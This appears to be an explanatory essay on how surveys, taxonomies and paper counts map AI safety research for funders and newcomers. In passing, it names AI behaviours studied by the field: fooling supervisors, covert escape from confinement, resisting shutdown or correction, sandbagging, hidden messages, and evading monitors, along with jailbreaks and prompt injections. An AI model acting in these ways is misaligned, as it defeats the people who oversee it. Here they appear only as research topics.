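# Mapping the AI safety field to guide funding and talent

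## What is a map of the AI safety field, and who uses one?

AI safety is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Technical researchers test what models can do, study their internal computations, or look for training methods that make their behaviour more reliable. Non-technical work covers policy, governance, advocacy and communication. AI companies, universities, charities and independent researchers do this work, and foundations, governments, investors and private donors pay for it. A field map is a structured survey of a field's research, organisations, people or funding, which people can consult when deciding what to work on or fund.

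Suppose a donor has $500,000 to give to AI safety. In an afternoon of searching, she can find the websites of several dozen organisations, but she probably won't learn which of them do much the same work, or whether the one she likes has already raised its budget for the year. An engineer who wants to leave a software job for safety research has a similar problem. Job adverts show who is hiring, but that is a poor guide to where one more person would matter.

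A donor to global health could begin with GiveWell, which studies charities in depth and publishes a short list of recommendations. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety and other projects, said it started a regranting programme partly because such donors had no equivalent of GiveWell. In regranting, a donor gives money to someone who knows the field better and lets that person choose what to fund. The regrantor then acts as a grantmaker, who finds, assesses and recommends projects for a funder and also has to know what already exists.

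### Where surveys draw the border

Nobody has settled whether AI safety includes misuse (people deliberately doing harm with AI), policy, or AI ethics. AI ethics deals mostly with harms from present systems, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs.

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) is a long index of technical research, posted on the forum LessWrong. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it.) The reviewers left out governance, and regretted that this also excluded some technical work, such as forecasting and the monitoring of computing power. Their 2025 edition also excludes misuse, strategy and AI rights, according to its *Methodology* page. MIT researchers maintain a database with a much wider scope, covering more than 1,600 AI risks from over 65 frameworks and papers.

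A dispute in the comments under the 2023 review shows how judgements about relevance can change funding totals. One reader pointed to 16 university projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded through a programme on safe learning systems, with grants of $250,000 to $800,000 each. A reviewer replied that only one of the researchers struck him as doing anything relevant to AGI (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks). The reader had gone through the abstracts and thought most of the projects were potentially relevant. He added that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), was a partner in the programme and that its staff helped evaluate the proposals. The 16 grants total between $4 million and $12.8 million, so including or excluding them changes the figure for "AI safety funding" by at least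 $4 million.

Head counts are just as sensitive to where the field's border is drawn. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* repeats his earlier estimate that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2022. One FTE is one full-time worker or the equivalent in part-timers. In 2023, the shallow reviewers put about 1,000 FTEs on a single line of their index, for the teams (mostly at AI companies) that adjust a model's outputs through further training, for example on human ratings. They remarked that this was not really an agenda. Both numbers are rough, but a year's growth cannot plausibly explain why one line of one survey is more than three times the total of the other. The two surveys counted different things, and a head count is close to useless unless it states which work it includes.

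### What a map can contain

Surveys of research usually organize the work by research agenda, meaning a line of research with a stated problem and an account of how solving it would help. For each agenda, the 2023 reviewers tried to give a one-sentence summary, a theory of change (their term for how the work would help), some names, an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs), recent outputs, critiques, funders and a rough budget. The entry on brain-like AGI, for example, lists one researcher, Steve Byrnes. He is trying to work out which brain circuits produce human social instincts, in the hope that developers could adapt some of them for AI. The entry's staffing estimate is 1 FTE, and its listed funder is Astera. Many other entries have only a question mark for staffing and funding.

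Issa Rice lists people and organisations working on AI safety on a public website, AI Watch. According to its *About* page, a person generally needs some original public output on the subject, but a blog post, a flowchart or even a Facebook post can be enough. Rice also included office managers at safety organisations, though he was unsure that he should, so counting everyone listed as a researcher would give too high a total. He warns on the front page that a listing is mostly a "sociological indication" and not a judgement that the person or organisation makes AI safer.

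He left funders off the site because he hoped that the Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik runs, would cover them. Grants are hard to map because funders announce, revise and pay them at different times. The 2023 shallow review listed a $68,000 grant to one researcher from a fund named Lightspeed Grants. The researcher wrote in the comments that he had received nothing and that Lightspeed had turned him down. About a week later, he reported that the donor Jaan Tallinn had increased the amount he was giving through Lightspeed, and that the fund now expected to pay the researcher, though it warned that the sum might change. Another commenter had heard that a partner fund posted the list of grants too early.

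Gaps are even harder to map, because missing work leaves no record. MIT's researchers track how organisations respond to AI risks and where the response falls short. The 2025 shallow review also counts a request for proposals (RFP) from Coefficient Giving as a map of the field. An RFP is a funder's public call for applications on topics it has chosen, so the topic list shows what one very large funder wants more of. A reader of the 2023 review suggested a grid instead. One axis would run from a single AI system, through pairs of humans and AIs, up to society as a whole, and the other from basic design to deployment and long-run economic pressure. He thought some of the cells were severely under-explored. He may well be right, but an empty cell can also mean that people tried the work and gave it up, or are doing it somewhere the mapmaker did not look.

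### From charity comparisons to shallow reviews

Regular mapping began as a service to donors. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the first of a series of yearly posts that reviewed the alignment literature and compared charities under 2016. Larks, the pseudonymous author, read what each organisation had published during the year and compared it with the organisation's budget, much as a securities analyst assesses companies. Larks had no common unit of benefit, such as the years of healthy life that evaluators of global health charities can count, and had to judge the papers one by one. The series covered 2016 to 2021.

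Rice had a different aim when he began AI Watch on October 23, 2017. He only wanted to keep track of who was in the field. He worried early on that the site might end up tracking the wrong thing.

By 2022 there was still no good account of who was doing what in technical alignment and why, or so Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland thought when they wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). They put about 75 hours into one. They expected to get some things wrong, and published anyway in the hope that readers would correct them. McAleese made his first count in the same year: the 300 technical FTEs, plus about 100 in non-technical work. (His 2025 update has roughly 600 and 500.)

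The first shallow review, published in late November 2023, said that most existing maps were too old to guide anyone, and that researchers had no shared knowledge of which ideas others had dropped or renamed, or why. It was meant mainly as a reference that a reader could search for a half-remembered idea from a conference, rather than as a guide for donors like Larks's, and it did not expect anyone to read it from end to end. It closed with "See you in 5 years", but new editions followed in 2024 and 2025. The index grew from about 200 links to about 300 and then about 800, which the reviews attributed to both a larger field and a more thorough search.

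### From a map to a choice

Donors in this field commonly use three criteria to turn a map into a decision. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do, tractability is how far extra effort would advance it, and neglectedness is how little effort it already receives. A map helps most with neglectedness, because the number of people working on an agenda is at least a rough measure of effort. It helps much less with tractability. Importance depends partly on beliefs that no survey of current activity can supply, including timelines, which are probability estimates of when transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) or an earlier milestone will arrive.

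The 2023 reviewers did make one judgement of this kind, with low confidence. They thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a model is computing, probably had enough people by then. They estimated 80 FTEs, with a question mark, but whether that is enough depends on how much one more person could contribute.

That is a question about marginal value, meaning the good done by the next dollar or person rather than by the average one. Say a research group spends $1 million a year and produces ten useful papers, an average of $100,000 per paper. The next $100,000 might produce nothing, because nobody in the group has time to supervise a new hire, or it might produce two papers, because the existing staff are waiting for computing time that the group cannot afford. Larks's comparison of output with budget gave this kind of average, and Larks then had to reason separately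 about what further money would do.

The effect of a grant or hire also depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. If a foundation would have paid for the extra paper anyway, our donor's $100,000 frees the foundation to spend $100,000 on something else, and her effect is whatever that spending achieves. To estimate it, she would need to know what other funders plan to do next, and a list of past grants is weak evidence about that.

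### Reasons to draw one, and reasons for doubt

The simplest argument for mapping the field is that it saves people from repeating each other's searches. After Larsen and Lifland spent their 75 hours, every later reader could skip some of that work. Assessing the work takes much longer than listing it. One commenter on the 2023 review had written up his view of somebody else's agenda about three times, and each write-up took him something like 100 hours, just to state clearly why he disagreed. A donor with a day job will not do that for dozens of agendas, but a shared index at least lets her see which few deserve the hours. It also helps newcomers, who can find the standing objections to an idea before they spend a year on it. With a list that covers the whole field, somebody is also likely to notice if two groups have independently started on the same problem, or if everyone has left one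 alone.

All of this assumes that the list represents the field fairly. The 2025 reviewers tried to include early-stage work, but conceded on their *Methodology* page that they mostly captured legible work, meaning work whose purpose and results an outsider can readily find and assess, such as published papers. The first edition had the same problem. A reader pointed out that it had no entry for the idea of surrounding an untrusted model with filters, monitors and weaker trusted models, so that the untrusted model could do useful work with less chance to cause harm. Some of this was already in blog posts. A staff member at Redwood Research, the organisation behind much of it, replied that more was on the way, and a paper on what Redwood calls AI control came out before the end of the year. The reviewers added an entry in response to the comments. Still, people close to Redwood knew about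 the agenda before the map listed it, and outside donors needed that entry most.

Another commenter claimed more broadly that most of the alignment work that will matter in the end is done under other names, such as control theory or differential geometry, and will join the field only once somebody sees the connection. He gave no list of this work, so the claim is hard to check. If he is right, a complete survey of work labeled "AI safety" would still miss most of the work that matters.

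A map can also be accurate without changing anyone's mind. The 2023 review advised readers who wanted to give money to leave the choice to specialists, by sending it to Manifund, the research training programme MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund or Lightspeed Grants. A donor who takes that advice doesn't need to read the other entries. The specialists may consult the map for her, or they may already know what it contains. Gavin Leech, who wrote the editorial in the 2023 review, helped assess applications for a public grant round with decisions due in July 2026, according to Manifund's *grantmaking ai* page. His years of surveying the field presumably shaped his votes, but it is much harder to find out whether the published surveys shaped anyone else's.

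## How are research directions surveyed and sorted?

In December 2025 the research consultancy Arb Research published the third shallow review of technical AI safety, with funding from Coefficient Giving. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts some 800 links into about 70 research agendas. The reviewers call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry. Across 70 entries, that still comes to about 140 hours, excluding the time spent collecting papers. Larsen and Lifland spent little more than half as long on their whole 2022 overview.

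### From 3,000 links to 70 agendas

The reviewers started with arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post papers before peer review. They took every paper whose title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", a rival term that some academics use. They added all papers by about 120 safety researchers, whether or not the papers used these terms. They also included every post on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish informal work, and every LessWrong post about AI. They searched a year of Twitter and several conference pages less systematically.

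After a few hundred links, the reviewers wrote software to fetch the pages. A language model then extracted details from each page, judged whether it was relevant and proposed an agenda for it. The reviewers gave the model one simple task at a time and checked its work, but it still systematically missed things, so they went through the filtered links again by hand. Language models were worse at designing the categories. The reviewers tried automatic clustering and asked a model to rebuild the taxonomy from the papers upwards, but neither worked well, so they designed the categories themselves. Some machine errors still got through, and one entry was published with invented paper titles.

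The reviewers' figures for how many links they collected and included differ. They mention over 3,000 collected links in one place and 2,000-odd in another, of which about 700 "made it in", but in the introduction they count about 800. On any of these figures, they left out more than half of the candidates.

Ten friends in the field read the 80-page draft, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. Several of the people thanked by name lead agendas on the list. They are the most likely to spot mistakes in their own entries, but also to want those entries to sound promising.

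In this review, AI safety means technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. That excludes misuse, strategy, policy, data centre security and general capability tests. However, one entry covers tests of whether models know enough to help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which is a misuse question. A donor who cares about misuse shouldn't take that entry as a measure of all work on misuse.

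The reviewers define an agenda loosely. Its members may share methods or aims, or it may be "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Anthropic's research on circuits, the working parts inside a model, counts as an agenda, and so does "iterative alignment", which means further training of a model. The 2023 edition estimated that about 1,000 FTEs worked on iterative alignment, while the 2025 estimate is more than 500 "in some sense". The drop is more likely due to a different guess than to half the workforce leaving.

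The reviewers arrange research agendas in a tree, and an item can appear on several branches. The 2025 tree first separates black-box work, which studies and changes a model's behaviour from outside, from white-box work, which looks at its internals. Other branches cover theory, evaluations, systems with safety designed in, the use of AI for safety research, and problems that arise among many AI systems. A year earlier, the main division was between controlling models and understanding them. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the reviewers remarked that much of the best work had ended up under "miscellaneous", so either their taxonomy was wrong or a tree was the wrong shape. They expect to adapt the 2025 version again, so comparing a branch's size across editions is a risky way to judge its growth.

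### One entry, field by field

The entry on safeguards is a good example because nearly all of its fields are filled in. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that a company puts around a model in use to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads). The table paraphrases Arb Research's published entry.

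| Field | What it records | Entry for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What people on the agenda do | Build layers of defence around a model in use, such as classifiers, monitors and quick responses to new attacks |
| Theory of change | How the work would help | Strong components stacked on an unsafe model can stop known and unknown attacks and reveal misuse, even if the model stays vulnerable |
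| General approach | The kind of work | Engineering |
| Target case | How difficult a situation the work is meant for | Average |
| Orthodox problems | Which problems on a fixed list the work would ease if it succeeded | AI that fools its human supervisors; a confined AI that gets out by covert means |
| See also | Neighbouring entries | Red-teaming (deliberate attacks on models); iterative alignment |
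| Some names | People to read or contact | 15 people, starting with Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and Jesse Mu |
| Critiques | Published objections | One paper, on disguising a model's internal activity from defences that watch it |
| Funded by | Who pays | Most of the big AI companies |
| Estimated FTEs | Rough staffing | 100+ |
| Some outputs | Papers and posts from the year | Six, among them *Constitutional Classifiers* and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* |

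The theory of change is the field in each entry that a donor most needs, and its quality varies. The one for safeguards makes a claim that somebody could dispute, for instance by showing that one attack gets through every layer. Inoculation prompting asks a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that a small bad habit doesn't spread into general bad behaviour. Under "theory of change", Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) repeats the text for all of iterative alignment, which lists hopeful assumptions about language models and never mentions inoculation. The entry for AI control, Redwood's agenda, has no theory of change.

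The reviewers adapted the "general approach" and "target case" categories from a grid by the researcher Richard Ngo. There are four general approaches. Engineering means changing a system and seeing whether its outputs improve. Behavioural work studies how inputs lead to outputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms inside the system. The fourth approach covers the mathematics and philosophy that supply concepts for the other three.

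The reviewers' notes define three target cases. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, and deception doesn't come easily to it. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive people without needing practice and hide messages in their outputs. The pessimistic case lies between these two. The entries use "average" where the notes use "optimistic", but both labels seem to refer to the same case, since iterative alignment is labelled "average" and rests on almost the same assumptions as the optimistic case. Anyone who takes "average" to mean the middle of the range will think safeguards are meant for harder conditions than the reviewers had in mind.

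The names follow mechanically from the papers, although they look like a directory of the agenda. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), the version on the review's website, the 15 people are exactly the first three authors listed on each of five outputs, in order. Ethan Perez co-wrote three of the five but isn't named, because he is never among the first three. The names in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which covers applying quick methods for looking inside models to concrete safety problems, must follow some other rule. The ten people named include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, but only three of the ten wrote or co-wrote any output in the entry.

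The staffing figures are rough. The reviewers estimate that control has 5 to 50 full-time-equivalent staff and that monitoring models' written reasoning has 10 to 100. They don't explain how they arrived at these ranges, and anyone who works on two agendas may be counted in both.

They searched for critiques through links between forum posts, Google Scholar citations and other tools. They found that technical critiques are rather rare, and think they missed many. So if they list only one critique for an agenda with over 100 people, that doesn't mean the field broadly accepts the agenda.

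### Sorting by problem instead

A second index, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), groups agendas by problem, across the branches of the tree. In August 2023, David "davidad" Dalrymple, who researches AI with formal safety guarantees, posted a list of core safety problems and how he hoped to solve them. The reviewers took 13 problems from it and guessed which ones each agenda would affect if it succeeded. They call the problems "orthodox" because they belong to one view of the field, which is mostly concerned with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had asked for something similar, a one-screen table with these problems as one axis.

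| Problem, in plain words | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training fail to carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool the people supervising it | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software supervising it | 13 |
| Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to survive and gather resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might get out by covert means | 8 |
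| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction and shutdown | 6 |
| Plans to prevent catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People can't negotiate with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds or goals aren't necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself take dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The plans that would prevent it may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

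The counts add up to 128, so the average agenda appears under nearly two problems. The top three problems account for more than 60% of the total.

The index is most useful for finding who is working on a given problem. The row with six agendas, for example, covers corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or switch it off. Four belong to the theory branch: agent foundations (the mathematics of what an agent is), tiling agents (how a system could modify itself and keep its goals), formal predictions of how powerful systems will behave, and a mixed group that studies why simple obedience falls short. The other two, "aligning to context" and "aligning what?", are about AI within human practices and institutions. A donor looking to fund corrigibility experiments would learn from this row that most of the work under that label is theoretical.

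People do run such experiments. The review's "other evals" entry covers tests of honesty, flattery and resistance to shutdown. Corrigibility research tries to prevent resistance to shutdown, but the entry isn't among the six. AI control is also missing, although it bears on at least two rows of the table because it is meant for models that nobody can trust. Its entry in the long post by Arb Research lists no orthodox problem.

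The zero is just as doubtful. Researchers on one agenda try to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. The reviewers say this would help with tasks that are too hard for people to check directly, which is very close to the problem in the last row. But they assigned the agenda only to the problem of fooled supervisors. If they had also assigned it to the last row, the zero would be a one. Some researchers would also deny that the last row describes a real problem, because they don't expect safety to depend on a single grand plan.

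The review also lists only three agendas that address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first: defences against poisoned training data, harm reduction for models that anyone can download, and a search for overlooked methods that make models both safer and more capable. The number is low because the review deliberately leaves out laws, treaties and agreements between companies, which would be the more obvious remedies. A commenter on the 2024 edition said their own work on collective intelligence was aimed directly at this problem but was not really technical AI safety.

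The counts also treat all agendas as equal in size. The six agendas for corrigibility list 54 outputs in total, slightly fewer than the 57 under red-teaming alone. And since the reviewers ask what an agenda would affect if it succeeded, ambitious agendas are listed under more problems. "Aligning what?", which would extend alignment to institutions, cultures and markets, appears under five problems, while safeguards, which companies already use, appear under two. A high count in this table is therefore weak evidence that a problem is being handled well, and readers who find a low one have reason to ask someone about it.

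### One paper in two taxonomies

Other people have divided the same research differently. In 2025 a postdoc at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, posted a taxonomy of technical safety research with 31 topics in eight groups. He called it a rough attempt and thought it probably favoured the areas he knew best. Many of his topics would be familiar from a machine learning course, such as distributional shift (when a model is used on data unlike its training data), uncertainty, privacy and formal verification. The shallow review's categories more often followed what people were working on.

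The 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance* is about filtering dangerous material out of the text that a model learns from. If the model never acquires the knowledge, someone who downloads it will find it much harder to restore a dangerous ability with some extra training. Arb Research lists the paper twice, under data filtering and under harm reduction for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the problem index, the data filtering entry counts towards two problems, goals that don't carry over and values that are hard to specify, while the open-weights entry counts towards a third, someone else deploying an unsafe system first.

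The CHAI scheme has no topic for open weights. The paper could go under data management, knowledge editing and unlearning, or perhaps safety during fine-tuning. A donor worried about downloadable models might look at the scheme and assume that nobody was working on the problem. The shallow review has a heading for open weights, with five outputs and an estimate of 10 to 100 FTEs.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The postdoc gave separate topics to privacy, model theft, watermarking and measuring a model's uncertainty, none of which has its own entry in the shallow review. Model theft is missing because the reviewers exclude security. Measuring uncertainty may be missing because few people do it for safety reasons, or because those who do rarely put "AI safety" in their abstracts. In the CHAI scheme, corrigibility is only one of seven examples under a topic about how strong optimization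 goes wrong, so readers would not notice a shortage of corrigibility research from that list.

The counts also depend on how finely a survey divides the research. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) splits the testing of models into 12 entries, mostly by what the tester is looking for. The postdoc sorted by method, and most of the 12 would fit under his benchmarking and red-teaming categories. Five of them (situational awareness, hidden messages, deception, scheming, and sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance) are closely related, and all five count towards the problem of fooled supervisors. If the reviewers had merged them, the count in that row of the table would drop from 26 to 22, even though the amount of research would be the same.

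Checking an apparent gap against a second taxonomy takes very little effort, and some will turn out not to be gaps. A difference between two schemes doesn't make one right and the other wrong.

### Schemes from 2026

The shallow reviews have come out late in the year, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October, though the team has talked about updating the index continuously. Two newer documents divide the field by different criteria.

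The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) roughly follows the life of a product, from assessing risks to building trustworthy systems and then controlling them. Building is divided into deciding what a system is for, designing it, and verifying that it works as specified. Secure infrastructure for evaluations has its own heading, whereas the shallow reviewers leave security out. A summary also arranges the priorities by policy area, which should suit a civil servant better than a list of agendas. But the priorities are what the contributors want done, and a topic may be listed because nobody works on it or because hundreds of people do and the contributors want more.

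*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (February 2026) starts from the stages of ordinary risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It reviews the literature on each stage for unresolved problems and discusses who is best placed to address them. It also separates problems caused by a lack of scientific or technical consensus from those caused by conflicts between AI companies' practices and established risk-management frameworks. This distinction is useful to a funder because a research grant might settle a scientific question but would do little where companies and standards bodies need to agree on something. Neither the shallow review's tree nor its problem index makes this distinction.

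### Work that leaves no paper

Every scheme that starts from published literature shares the bias towards legible work that the shallow reviewers admit to. Their bias begins with the search, which picks up a paper if it contains one of three phrases or if its author is among about 120 chosen researchers. The search term "steerability" brings in some academics who avoid the word "alignment", but the review misses relevant work under other names unless its author is among the 120 or a reviewer happens to know of it. Arb Research also used only public information, so the review leaves out private documents that circulate among researchers and whatever AI companies keep internal, and the reviewers can't tell how much they are missing.

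The format of the entries adds to the bias toward published work. A reviewer with two hours can summarize a paper from its abstract and introduction, list its authors and look up who has cited it. For a half-formed idea that exists in three people's notes, the reviewer would have to leave most of the fields blank, and two hours probably isn't enough to find out whether the idea is any good.

To compensate, the team asked people involved in most of the agendas that had published nothing during the year whether it had missed something. It moved those agendas to the bottom of the review instead of deleting them, and kept a separate "graveyard" for the ones it knew to be inactive, so readers can tell which agendas had no recent publications and which had been abandoned. The team also invited corrections and warned that leaving out a person or paper is not strong evidence against their relevance.

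One researcher noticed that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had left out their work on "social-instinct AGI", which had been in the 2023 review. They pointed this out in the comments, and the reviewers restored the section. Until then, a newcomer comparing the two editions could easily have thought the agenda was dead. But commenting mainly helps people who read the forum and whom the reviewers already know. Someone with an unpublished idea and no contacts in the field is unlikely to comment to ask for an entry.

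Interviews capture some of what a literature search can't find. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, draws on 17 semi-structured interviews with safety experts. Its rationale is that many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. The interviews covered how things might go wrong, what people should do about it and how the field had done so far. Seventeen people can't represent a field of several hundred, and their answers are harder to check than a paper. The interviewer also has to know whom to ask, so the method doesn't help someone without contacts.

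Grantmakers also find a published paper easier to assess than a conversation, so they are likely to overlook work that is missing from the map. Some of that work will be cheap and valuable, but some will be unwritten because researchers tried to write it down and found that it didn't make sense.

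## What do counts of papers show?

The shallow reviewers went through their links by hand before listing them. A bibliometric survey, which studies publications statistically, often covers more papers than its authors have time to read, so they set rules for which papers to collect, which of those count as AI safety, and which topic each paper belongs to. They then count papers or citations by topic, year or institution. Anyone who has the rules can repeat the count, which is an advantage over a reviewer's judgement. But a modest change to one rule can halve or double the total.

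### Searching by word or by author

The simplest way to collect papers is to search a database for words. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote searches for 11 areas, including value alignment, fairness, privacy and AI policy, and ran them on three academic databases for the years 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic, and called this figure "purity". Purity doesn't measure how many relevant papers a search missed, so a very narrow search could have perfect purity and still miss almost everything. The team also dropped some areas, such as verifiability, because no search gave clean enough results, so those areas have no count, however much work has been done in them.

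Juric and colleagues found rapid growth from 2015, mostly in research on explaining what AI systems do, and almost nothing on AI policy before 2018. They covered a much broader literature than the shallow reviews. The most common keywords included decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738), older techniques that rarely come up in discussions of superintelligence. Their figures are now useful mainly as history, and they warned that some of the growth might only reflect an increase in places to publish.

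The alternative is to start from people and organisations known for safety work, as the shallow reviewers did for part of their search. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, did this because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. They took an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work up to July 2025 from 35 labs and individual authors, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. The resulting corpus has 1,780 papers.

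Some of the individual authors on the list came from the 2024 shallow review, so a researcher whom the reviewers overlooked is more likely to be missing from this corpus too. A gap that appears in both surveys is therefore weaker evidence than the same gap in two independent searches. The list also includes Meta and Google Research, which publish on nearly everything in machine learning. The team screened the papers for relevance, but the examples they cite from the safety side include two that few donors would think of as safety research, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* and *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*.

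For comparison, they collected all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The two corpora are almost the same size, but this isn't evidence of the relative size of the fields, because adding a third ethics conference or removing Google Research would have changed the ratio.

### One dataset, four totals

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) combined a word search with a language model to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that these institutions published between January 2020 and March 2025, then narrowed the set in stages.

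| Rule | Papers |
|---|---|
| Any generative AI paper from the 11 institutions | 9,439 |
| Title or abstract contains a safety word | Roughly 3,500 to 4,700 |
| A language model agrees that the paper is about safety or reliability | 1,178 |
| Each institution gets credit only for its share of the authors | 693 |

The second row is an estimate, because the team says only that the word search "roughly halved" the set and that the language model then removed around two-thirds of what was left. The safety words they searched for include "evaluation", "testing", "control" and "risk". Nearly every paper that introduces a new model also evaluates it, so a word search alone will pick up a lot of ordinary research. The language model removed most of it, but the write-up gives three different names for that model, so this step is hard to repeat.

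The last row uses fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This keeps a company from getting full credit for a paper that one employee helped write. It also lowers the safety total by about 40%, because many of the co-authors work elsewhere.

So estimates from one dataset of the share of generative AI research that is about safety range from about an eighth to about half. After adjusting for authorship, Strauss and colleagues put the share at 12% for the universities and 16% for the companies. Even these figures use a broad definition of safety that includes bias, privacy and general reliability. They also cover only 11 prominent institutions, so they can't be generalized to AI research as a whole.

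The choice of what to count matters as much. The universities wrote more of the generative AI papers than the companies did (3,578 to 1,527, adjusted for authorship), but the companies have more citations (119,845 to 78,858). OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations would be nearly three-quarters higher if it included those to the 2022 paper in which OpenAI described training language models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, but the dataset contains only an earlier version, with no citations recorded.

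### How large is the gap after deployment?

Strauss and colleagues mainly found that companies study models in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use them. The companies' safety papers are mostly about alignment and testing, while universities now do most of the research on bias. To find work on deployment, the team searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, factual accuracy, disclosure, copyright, and behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

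Those are percentages of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. Most generative AI papers aren't about any kind of risk, so a low figure was almost certain. The same table gives the share of papers in each area that count as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Multiplying this out gives about 114 safety papers in these areas, or 16% of the 693 safety papers, if no paper falls into two areas. That is still a small part of the safety research, but much more than 4%.

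The search words are also a loose measure of research on deployment. A paper on using a language model to analyse financial reports would match "financial" without studying any harm, while a study of how office workers use a chatbot might match nothing. The team had two language models classify the papers on testing and evaluation. The models classified between 15% and 35% as dealing substantially with systems in real use, but both left many papers unclassified.

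The gap looks more convincing in particular areas. The universities have 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 16 on behavioural risks to the companies' 6. The team found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, even though families had already sued one chatbot company over alleged harm to teenagers. Rewording the search might turn up a few more papers, but probably not dozens.

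The team blames commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. The team's data can't distinguish these causes from a third they discuss, limited access to records of how people use the companies' products. The companies hold these records, and outside researchers mostly rely on press reports and a few old collections of chat logs. If access is the main obstacle, a grant to a university group would do little without an agreement to share data. The team would like companies to give accredited researchers protected access to these records, with legal protection for both sides.

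### Safety and ethics in separate papers

Strauss and colleagues count research on bias as safety research, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat it as the core of a different field, so they can ask how closely the two fields are connected.

They found many subjects that researchers in both fields study, including how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, how to stop malicious use, and how to learn what people value. The two fields have different reasons for studying them. For example, an ethics researcher may want an explanation so that someone refused a loan can challenge the decision, while a safety researcher may want one to monitor or control the model. Other subjects hardly overlap. Only the ethics papers discuss racial disparity or how people can appeal against automated decisions, and only the safety papers discuss self-improving agents or backdoor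 attacks.

To measure how much the two fields engage with each other, the pair had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it addresses the other field's positions and on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. The 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both scales counted as "disengaged". Of the other 163, the pair classed 72 as placing the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 as building real connections, and 32 as attacking the other field. Attacks were rare on both sides, at 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

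A low score doesn't show a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, which is how the pair describe disengagement. Someone writing about bias in hiring software has no particular reason to mention loss of control over superintelligence, and their paper would score 1 just for keeping to its subject, so the 95.4% is better evidence of specialisation than of hostility.

The scores are less certain than their decimal places imply. The pair scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. That may have corrected some human mistakes, but the higher figures no longer measure independent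 agreement. A different judge would probably still call most papers disengaged, but the split among the 163 could easily change.

The most useful result for a funder may be which subjects lack connecting papers. About 30% of the 59 connecting papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with making models robust to attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover. Yet safeguards from one field can interfere with the other's aims. For example, the pair cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups.

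### Three companies and 61 papers

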